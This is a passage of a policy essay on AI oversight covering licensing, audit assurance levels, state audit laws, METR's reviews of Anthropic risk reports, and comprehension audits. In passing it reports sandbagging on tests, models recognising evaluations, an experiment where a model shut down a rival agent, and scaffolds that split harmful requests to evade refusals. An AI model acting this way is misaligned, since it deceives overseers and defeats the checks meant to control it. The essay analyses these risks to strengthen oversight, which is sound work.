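Guha and colleagues' point about standards has held up better. A licence might require every AI system to explain its decisions, but existing methods do not work well on the most advanced systems, researchers disagree about which methods are valid, and a system built to be explainable may be less accurate. Other goals conflict with each other, since protecting people's privacy can make it harder to reduce discrimination. If a licensing agency demanded safety, fairness, privacy and accuracy all at once, no applicant could fully meet its conditions,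 and its officials would end up choosing among them case by case. Guha and colleagues also worry that heavy rules would protect the companies that are already dominant.

They prefer measures that help the government learn what is going wrong, mainly adverse-event reporting. In medicine, this means doctors and manufacturers report harm a product may have caused. They also favour public oversight of outside auditors and advise against a new super-agency for AI.

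Carpenter and Ezell approach the problem through the history of drug regulation. The thousands of patients who take a drug all take the same molecule, so their experiences add up to evidence about it. An AI model isn't fixed in this way, because other companies can retrain it slightly or put it in a new scaffold, and either change can alter the risk. The agency then has to decide whether the altered model needs a new licence and whether earlier incident reports still apply to it.

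The harms of AI are also harder to list than those of drugs. Drug regulators know to check the liver, because so many drugs pass through it, and they have decades of measurements of how often damage occurs and how severe it is. With AI, it may be impossible to assign a probability even to an anticipated harm, and some of the worst harms may be ones nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008. Those tests included bad scenarios, but none with a severe enough fall in house prices.

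Even mature regulators have trouble enforcing their own orders. When the FDA approved new drugs in 2008, manufacturers committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI. Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless say their argument is not "an impossibility result". The conditions for approving AI models may be missing now but could appear later.

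Dean Ball, a policy writer, opposes binding safety standards for now because he expects rules drawn up by "bureaucrats sitting around a table" to make safety practices worse. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, he concedes that the public relies mostly on faith in the leading laboratories. But he expects advanced AI to soon change both what standards can achieve and what people want from them, so rules written now could become outdated. He wrote just after OpenAI reported using early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve that model's own training. ControlAI's list of prohibitions includes AI systems that improve other AI systems, so it would outlaw something the industry was already doing, whether or not anyone could yet measure the danger.

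Ball would have private experts check whether developers keep their published safety promises, much as accountants check a company's financial statements. He discloses that he owns a small stake in a company that insures AI and is an unpaid adviser to an institute that works on verification. Both organizations could benefit from a market for such checks.

### Replies from the licensing side

Supporters of licensing can answer the objection about standards with the history that Carpenter and Ezell themselves recount. A regulator's ability to write rules for testing depends heavily on its power to withhold approval, because firms follow the prescribed method when approval depends on the result. On this view, governments should create a licence before good standards exist.

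The history of drug regulation only partly supports this. In 1906, the federal government gained the power to inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale. It got a veto over new drugs only in the 1930s, and the power to demand proof that they worked in 1962. In the meantime, pharmacologists and statisticians had learned how to run informative trials. The veto and the science of testing drugs developed together, and crises sped up both. A similar process for AI might take decades, which won't reassure anyone who thinks AI could do irreversible damage sooner.

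This is also the best reply to Guha and colleagues' preference for incident reports. Reports work well for harms that are frequent, recognisable and survivable, because each report helps to prevent the next harm. They would be useful after something like the Hugging Face attack. They offer much less protection against a catastrophe that happens once, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually has this flaw. A licensing agency for AI could also collect incident reports, as the FDA collects adverse-event reports on drugs it has already approved.

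On staffing, defenders of licensing can say that the agency would have few companies to examine. Frontier developers need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and Carpenter and Ezell agree that a small number of large firms would be easier to supervise. But they also point out that more efficient training methods keep reducing the cost of building a capable model, so the number of applicants could grow. Sanders and Casar's bill handles the shortage of experts more bluntly, with a pause that would last until the new department was fully staffed. A failure to hire would then delay developers instead of letting them proceed unexamined. If Guha and colleagues are right that government can't recruit enough technical people, the pause would become an indefinite ban, which some supporters of the bill might welcome.

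Licensing would fill a gap in Ball's alternative. A private examiner who checks only whether a company has kept its promises must pass a company that promised very little. Ball accepts that recent state laws let developers choose their own safeguards, and sees this as partly a strength, because nobody knows what the best safeguards are. People who favour licensing question why a company should be free to proceed when nobody knows this.

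### Who has to prove what

That disagreement is about the burden of proof. The proposals differ most in what happens when nobody can establish whether a model is safe.

| Proposal | What needs permission | If the evidence about a model is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing advanced AI, then deploying each model | No approval, so no deployment |
| ControlAI's scheme | Large training runs, large data centres, applications | No safety case, so no development or deployment |
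| National AI Charter Act | Operating an AI company, then releasing high-risk systems | No release of a high-risk system |
| S. 2938 | Deployment, in return for taking part in federal tests | The developer may deploy after taking part |
| FRONTIER Act | Working as an independent assessor of developers | The developer may proceed unless the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing, though outside evaluators must register | The developer may proceed unless a judge agrees to stop it |

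The burden of proof hardly mattered with the braking controller, because a competent reader hired by either side could find the faulty timer. With a neural network, there may not be enough evidence to settle the question, and then whoever carries the burden loses. This strengthens the part of the case for licensing that would put the burden on the developer, which chose the design and has the weights, the training records and the staff who built the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would instead have to demonstrate a specific and serious danger in a system that it didn't build and can't read. Outside evaluators would help by having to report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but they can't read the system either.

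Moving the burden to the developer doesn't create evidence, however. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a fairly good test catches 40 of them but wrongly fails 95 of the 950 safe ones. It passes 865 models, of which 10, or a little over 1%, are dangerous. A regulator willing to accept a 2% risk can license every model that passes and refuse the rest.

A test that can't tell dangerous models from safe ones, and fails one in ten at random, would pass 900 models, 45 of them dangerous. The risk would still be 5%, as it was before the test. The same regulator would now have to refuse every model, while one prepared to accept a 10% risk would have no reason to refuse any, including those that failed. Either way, the test would no longer affect the decision. If Carpenter and Ezell are right about deep uncertainty, nobody even knows that the risk is 5%.

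So illegibility makes it more important who bears the burden of proof, but it also makes a licence for a finished model less informative. If the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, refusing licences without knowing whether the models are safe can still be sensible, but the government should call the policy a moratorium and defend it as one, including the loss of whatever useful systems it keeps off the market. A safety certificate based on a test that can't detect the danger would be worse than no certificate, because people would rely on it.

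This problem affects the other licences less. An examiner can verify a company's security, a data centre's customer records or a block on the delete command without reading any weights, and a developer can produce convincing evidence of each. A sensible agency would start with these licences and approve general-purpose models only if it became competent to judge them. Developers would also have a commercial reason to build systems that the agency could check more easily, for example by enforcing limits in ordinary code. That incentive is the strongest argument for licensing systems that nobody can yet read, but it depends on officials who can tell whether a safeguard is real, however well the developer describes it.

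## Independent audits with deep access

Officials who can't judge a safeguard themselves can send in an expert. Brundage and colleagues want outside experts with access to confidential material to audit the leading AI companies. The auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with the law, good industry practice and the company's own policies. They would not decide whether a model may go on sale, so a government could require audits with or without licences.

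Brundage and colleagues think public disclosure alone isn't enough. A company has good reason to keep some safety work secret, because a full description of a safeguard would help people break it. Most outsiders couldn't interpret the technical records anyway. The public therefore depends on the company's own account, and the company wants to release its model before its competitors do. Safety teams can be pressured to narrow their questions or sign off early, and even without pressure, close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Government testers in Britain and the United States have already found problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

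Careful companies would gain too. At present, a careless competitor can make the same safety claims while spending less, and customers can't tell the difference. Credible audits would let customers, investors and insurers see which companies are careful. But this only works if most companies take part. If only the responsible ones pay for audits, their costs rise and the riskiest companies remain unexamined.

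Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits. The co-authors also include Dean Ball, who opposes binding safety standards for now, although co-authorship doesn't commit anyone to every claim in the paper.

### Auditing the whole company

A favourable finding about one product can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose auditors spend a month attacking a company's best-known chatbot, and every safeguard holds. The company's researchers may be using a stronger model internally with the safeguards off. A week after the audit, an engineer may give the chatbot a new tool or loosen a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when a scaffold splits the request into innocent-looking steps. Thieves who copy the weights from a poorly guarded server can run the model without the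 chatbot's filters.

Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors, meaning that the auditor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. To avoid them, they propose that auditors examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance together. Governance includes who can approve a release, what incentives the people who wrote safety documents had, and whether staff cut corners. Auditors would learn much of this from interviews, meeting notes and decision logs, which would also help them judge how far to trust the technical documents. Much of the work therefore doesn't require people who can read code or model weights.

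### The four assurance levels

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and readers of its conclusions need to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how much confidence a conclusion deserves, not how favourable it is, so an auditor could establish at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't give serious help with cyberattacks, that it tested the model properly before release, and that it isn't using a more dangerous model elsewhere.

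At AAL-1, or limited assurance, a small team examines one system. It has only black-box access to the model, but more than a customer gets. The team can query several versions, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and see the model's intermediate reasoning. The developer also supplies an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards and written statements about how it trained the model, and the team interviews a few key staff. The team runs its own private tests and might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could still miss an ability that appears only after skilled prompting, and it has to take the developer's word for most of the testing history and that there are no other dangerous models.

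At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, records of computing power and past incidents, and the developer's unredacted safety case. They interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams. They can also remove every safeguard and use some access to the model's internals to look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

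AAL-2 auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's evaluations, which could expose a company that had published only the flattering results. They would read the release records to see whether managers followed their own approval procedure. They would also use a statistical signature to confirm that customers are getting the model the auditors examined. But the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss a secret training run or competent fraud.

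AAL-3, high assurance, is meant to catch most concealment. The auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any system, process or decision. They monitor the company continuously, review large training runs and releases as they happen, and study the models' internal workings. The company can't pay them directly. They also need compute accounting, which is a reliable record of what the company's chips were doing. A company that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for. If its declared training and its customers' use explain only 5 million, the auditors would want to know how the other 2.2 million were used, since they could have gone into training a model the company claims not to have.

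AAL-4, very high assurance, addresses the possibility that those records are false. Auditors at this level would assume that a rich and determined opponent is trying to cheat. They would keep logs that reveal tampering, take apart samples of the hardware, make unannounced inspections and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Several teams would work separately, so that corrupting one would not be enough to defeat the audit. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

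| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if investment began soon |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 if investment began soon |

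Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They don't recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for general use yet, because neither was technically or organisationally possible when they wrote. They want the leading companies to run trials of AAL-3 first.

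The scale is a better measure of how far to trust a company than of how far to trust a model. Each level removes some of the ways a company could mislead its auditors. But even with white-box access, an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as people intend. An honest developer that misunderstands its own model could therefore get a clean report at a high level, which is one reason some people also want to audit how well developers understand their models.

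### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois now requires part of this by law. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after similar bills in California and New York, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The law, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in ControlAI's scheme. The audit requirement applies to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including that of affiliated companies. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own written rules for managing catastrophic risks. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

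The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A firm might meet this condition with experts it hired for an earlier job. The Act sets no separate qualification for the lead auditor, who must sign the report, but the report must list everyone who took part.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which could create conflicts of interest. AAL-3 would not allow this arrangement.

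The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are compatible with deep access, and Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest supervised work on site to protect secrets.

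In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. The auditor must also disclose its methods, the kinds of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency-management agency and its attorney general. If these officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see the full report in some cases.

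The audit provisions don't require anyone to examine source code or weights. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to write a framework, follow it, publish certain documents and avoid false statements about risk. That section mentions weights only as something to protect from theft or tampering. If a developer promises in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons before release, and to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above a limit, the auditor has to find out whether the developer ran the test and added any safeguards it called for. The Act doesn't require the auditor to find out whether the test could have detected the danger.

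A determined auditor might still end up reading code. If a developer promised in its framework that ordinary software would block a dangerous command, someone would have to inspect that software to establish compliance, and "reasonably necessary" access should cover it. But this gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because promising a specific block in code invites closer inspection than promising "appropriate measures". The Act limits the vagueness a little by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of weights and the risks from using models internally. Each developer still describes its own approach to them, including its criteria for deciding when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need new disclosures.

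On the AAL scale, Illinois requires something like the organisational half of AAL-2, which covers decision-making and internal controls, but not the technical half, in which auditors rerun tests and attack the model. The penalties may not encourage companies to do much more. An earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking the framework, and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the audit duty applies and about the price of one AAL-2 audit, so publishing a bad report might hurt a company more than the fine.

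California's SB 53, signed in 2025, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's risks. It doesn't require developers to hire any. The year before, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act differ on whether it requires an audit. An early version of the bill did, which probably explains some of the confusion. The amended law follows California's approach much more closely and appears to contain no general duty to hire an outside auditor. If so, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a developer to let an outsider check its compliance every year.

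A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets developers comply by meeting federal requirements instead, provided the state has designated them as equivalent and they include independent audits that are about as strict or stricter. A voluntary federal agreement probably would not qualify.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has such an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to the kind of system that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

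Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for skills relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and for attempts to get into other computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

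The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. An article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called the accord "nonbinding" after that meeting.

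The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. One company could meet the December deadline by hiring a small team for three weeks of black-box tests, while another might open its records to auditors for a year. The auditors will also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and a similar lack of standards held up New York City's bias audits. Still, the accord could bring outside auditors into the six companies a year before Illinois requires them, and their practices may become the custom that later laws adopt.

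### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has already reviewed one of these companies' safety claims. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its Claude Mythos 5 model and an unreleased model used inside the company. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a Japanese trade article, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026). In one experiment, several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

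Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and that the company would very probably have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic supports the last claim with its experience of earlier models, details of how it trained the new ones, and the results of its alignment tests. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any remaining misalignment.

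METR's assessment of this argument appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, which did not alter their conclusions. The review falls short of even AAL-1 on the AAL scale in one respect, because it did not include testing the models, but the reviewers had more access than most outsiders get because they could read what Anthropic had withheld from the public.

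Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. This reassurance is temporary, because a more capable model would weaken it even if nothing else changed. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

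Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Judging by the limitations Anthropic lists, a danger could go undetected because the models recognise tests more often than the company believes, or because they misbehave only in situations that nobody has thought to test. In either case, a well-aligned model and a dangerous one could produce much the same results, so good results would be weak evidence of alignment.

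The review partly supports Brundage and colleagues' case for access. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the METR reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers learned this from reading a document, and they might have learned more about the monitoring from logs and interviews. More access would have helped less with the tests, because an auditor can watch a company run every test and still not know whether the tests would expose a misaligned model.

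METR had much deeper access for its next review. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers guessed that help from AI was a large part of the reason, and acknowledged some disagreement within their team. METR accepts no payment for this work, although the companies give it access to models and free use of them.

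METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Chan and Huamani report that redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The work resembled AAL-2 in length and sources, but it dealt with one question at one company, which had invited METR in.

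### Subjective judgment and weak science

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objects that audits of this kind require subjective judgments. Illinois's wording gives the objection some support, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer has "substantially" complied or whether a departure from its framework is "material". A company that can choose between them will be tempted to hire the more lenient one.

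But many of an auditor's questions are factual, such as whether the company ran the test it described, whether managers waited for the result, and whether customers received the model that was tested. Answering them doesn't require a general theory of AI safety. Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough does require judgment, but so does the work of product inspectors, and of accountants, who have to decide which errors matter. Brundage and colleagues would make these judgments less arbitrary through standard procedures, a chance for the company to correct factual mistakes, and an accreditation body able to discipline auditors. The objection is a reason to set clearer standards, and perhaps to take the choice of auditor away from the developer, but not to leave the same judgments to the company's own staff, who have more reason to be lenient.

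David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects instead that the science behind AI safety tests is too weak to support compulsory audits. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a developer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's view that existing evaluations can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. A score may change because a question is multiple-choice instead of open-ended, or because someone rearranged the answers. If a test counts refusals, a model would score well by turning away every user who mentions suicide, including those it ought to direct to help. A test with one question per conversation can miss a model that complies on the fifth request.

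Developers use the same weak tests to decide whether to release a model. If the science behind those tests is too poor for an auditor to rely on, it is also too poor for the company, and an outside auditor can at least report its weaknesses. Much of an audit doesn't depend on this science. Security specialists already know how to test whether an intruder could steal a file, and an accountant can compare a company's chips with its records of computing power.

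Sacks's objection is much stronger against an audit that must decide whether a model is safe. METR avoided the problem by giving its best guess and the reasons to distrust it. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may likewise decline to give an opinion. An Illinois auditor will mainly describe whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, and a company can comply with a framework whose tests don't work. The Act doesn't stop the auditor from adding that nobody knows whether the tests work, but it doesn't require the auditor to investigate.

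## Requiring people to understand what they build

An auditor under the Illinois law could find that a company followed all its own rules even if nobody there understood the code it was using. Some researchers consider that lack of understanding a danger in itself, now that AI systems write most of the new code at the leading companies. They want outside examiners to question the people responsible for a piece of AI research and to stop the work if those people can't explain it.

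### Approval without comprehension

The position rests on a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers an AI system that builds a new one of similar or greater ability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross this line.

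The statement doesn't say what a person must know before approving something. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and infer that a company can honour the statement only if its staff understand what the AI has written. The inference is sound if approval is meant to stop bad changes, because a person who can't tell good changes from bad ones will approve both. Approval without comprehension does have other uses, such as slowing the process down and giving a court someone to hold responsible, though the latter is hardly fair to the person who signed.

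Bodkin and colleagues collect signs that people are already losing their understanding of what they build. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that the AI did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the output. An OpenAI researcher wrote that they barely look at raw code any more. In open-source AI projects, human reviewers now comment less per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who learned it without AI. The experiment is stronger evidence than the anecdotes, although people learning an unfamiliar library may not behave like experts directing a project they designed.

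A team can lose this understanding even if each member is competent. *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (Storey, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean the growing gap between a system's structure and its team's shared understanding of how it works and how to change it. The paper cites several programmers who described getting lost in their own projects.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum a person in a given role must understand to oversee an AI system's work meaningfully. They divide it into three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for the lack of another.

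An engineer above the threshold could find the braking controller's faulty timer even if an AI assistant had described the code fluently but incorrectly. She could also work out for herself why the controller has to react to a lost signal within 20 milliseconds. She would know when the evidence was too weak to continue and someone more senior had to decide. Lin and colleagues would test these abilities without AI assistance, for instance by planting a bug and asking her to diagnose it.

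Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While the AI works well, the tests pass and nobody notices what the staff have forgotten. Then something unusual happens, and the staff can't reconstruct what the system did. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that locates the point of collapse, and understanding might instead fade gradually. They also say that more accurate AI won't remove the risk, because people get less practice at catching mistakes when mistakes are rare. There would then be fewer failures, but each might be harder to recover from, so the total harm could rise or fall.

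If people in some role can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues would redesign the work, narrow the role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone able to exercise it. They don't want to leave an employee in place merely to take the blame. But they describe the threshold as "not a regulatory proposal", and they don't specify an examiner, a pass mark or a penalty. Comprehension audits are an attempt to supply all three for frontier developers.

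### How a comprehension audit works

The auditors would preferably come from outside the company and stay for months, with about the access that AAL-2 provides. They would first learn the company's systems much as a new technical employee does, then follow code changes, experiments, the allocation of computing power and upcoming releases.

The auditors examine one "contribution" at a time, which is a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a change to the training recipe or a finished experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or hundreds of AI agents' runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much the AI did. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or novel, or because of a warning sign such as a team's output rising while its reviewers comment less.

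The auditors read the code, the design documents and the experimental records without telling the team. They may then drop a contribution if they explain why in writing, unless they selected it at random. If they keep it, they notify the team and schedule a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to learn what they should already know. Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days that is. The company decides who attends, but the auditors can summon anyone else who had a material role. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

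The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails, and they follow up on the answers. The contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or suggest an answer. They must say if an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the contributors understood when they approved it. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer.

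| Depth required | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team reached its decisions | Detailed answers, including about unusual cases and failures |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | What the results were, how the team got them and what looked odd |
| Limited | The model's internals, the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

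The team passes if it meets these standards. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it falls short in a less important area or because an expert recently left. It fails if it has even one critical gap or gives a pattern of weak answers about something important.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they drafted with an AI model. In one, a five-person team has built a program that trains a model with many settings, scores the results and automatically sends the best version to a queue that other teams use. AI agents wrote about 70% of the program, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the lead answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing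 scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first with scores for tests that were never run. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

In the other case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the test, gets a normal one and publishes the report. The engineer can list the likely causes and knows the question is still open, but can't justify discarding the first result. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the audit penalises ignorance of the work, not poor scientific judgment. Bodkin and colleagues think this removes a reason to hide mistakes. It also means a pass doesn't guarantee that the work is right.

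After a failure, the contributors stop developing the affected work, and the company pauses the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use. The pause ends when the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accreditation body or the company's own oversight staff. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't use an appeal to gain time to study. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company may not discipline individuals for what they didn't know.

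### How many audits are enough

Auditors could examine only a small part of a company's work this way, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to expose a widespread loss of understanding. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail. A contribution chosen at random then passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the audits are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the probability of finding at least one failure is

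*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.0075. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same 99% chance, and 17 would find a failure only 58% of the time.

Independence means that the result of one audit doesn't change the odds for the next. Suppose one of four equally productive teams understands none of its work, and the other three understand all of theirs. If the auditors draw 17 contributions at random from the whole company, the calculation still holds. But because learning a team's systems takes time, the auditors might be tempted to draw all 17 from one team. If they picked that team at random, their chance of finding a failure would be only 25%.

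The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, 17 audits at a true failure rate of 25% have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, instead of 99%. If one contribution in six would fail, all 17 audits would still pass about 5% of the time, so a quarter without failures is weak evidence against failure rates lower than that. Random audits can therefore reveal a general decline, but they would probably miss a single dangerous contribution. The auditors would have to rely on warning signs to find rarer problems.

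### Nuclear operators and pilots

Governments already examine people whose misunderstanding could kill others. *Operators' Licenses*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who operates the controls of an American nuclear reactor to pass a written examination and an operating test. The written examination covers reactor theory, the plant's safety systems and how those systems can fail. In the operating test, the candidate walks through the plant and handles normal and emergency situations, usually in a simulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fails a candidate in the simulator for more than one critical deficiency.

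The licence covers one facility and lasts at most six years, but ends sooner if the operator leaves the company. Operators take a new operating test every year and must keep up with changes to the plant's design. An operator who hasn't worked enough shifts in a quarter must spend at least 40 hours under supervision before resuming. A candidate who fails can reapply after two months, after six months if they fail again, and only every two years after that.

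Charter and commuter pilots take a written or oral knowledge test every year as well as a flight check. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Crewmember Testing Requirements* requires the pilot to be "the obvious master of the aircraft". A pilot who fails the check can't fly charter or commuter flights until they pass.

These regimes show that a mature industry can tolerate compulsory examinations in which people who fail immediately lose their duties. But they examine everyone, so they have no sampling problem, and their subject is easier. A reactor has a settled design, and examiners know what should happen when a pump fails. A comprehension auditor has to question people about work they finished last month and may know better than anyone else. Simulators also have the advantage of making candidates act instead of explain. Lin and colleagues' planted bugs would bring some of that advantage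 to an AI audit.

Pilots have stronger rights than audited researchers would. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can re-examine a pilot at any time but must describe a reasonable basis for doing so, and an appeal normally suspends orders against the pilot's certificate, except in an emergency. A comprehension audit would need no grounds, and its restrictions would continue during an appeal. The difference is defensible because a pilot could lose a livelihood, while a researcher would only have to wait. The FAA can also retest pilots whose examiner did a poor job, according to AOPA's *Two possible outcomes*, and an audit review board would need a similar power to re-audit teams that a lax auditor had passed.

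Appeals depend on clear standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes a candidate for a senior operator's licence who failed the test but won an appeal before a panel of judges in 2014, because the NRC's staff had departed from their own manual on consistent examinations. The grading rules for comprehension audits are much looser, because failure depends on whether a gap is "significant", and two auditors could easily disagree about that.

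### Examining people on something nobody understands

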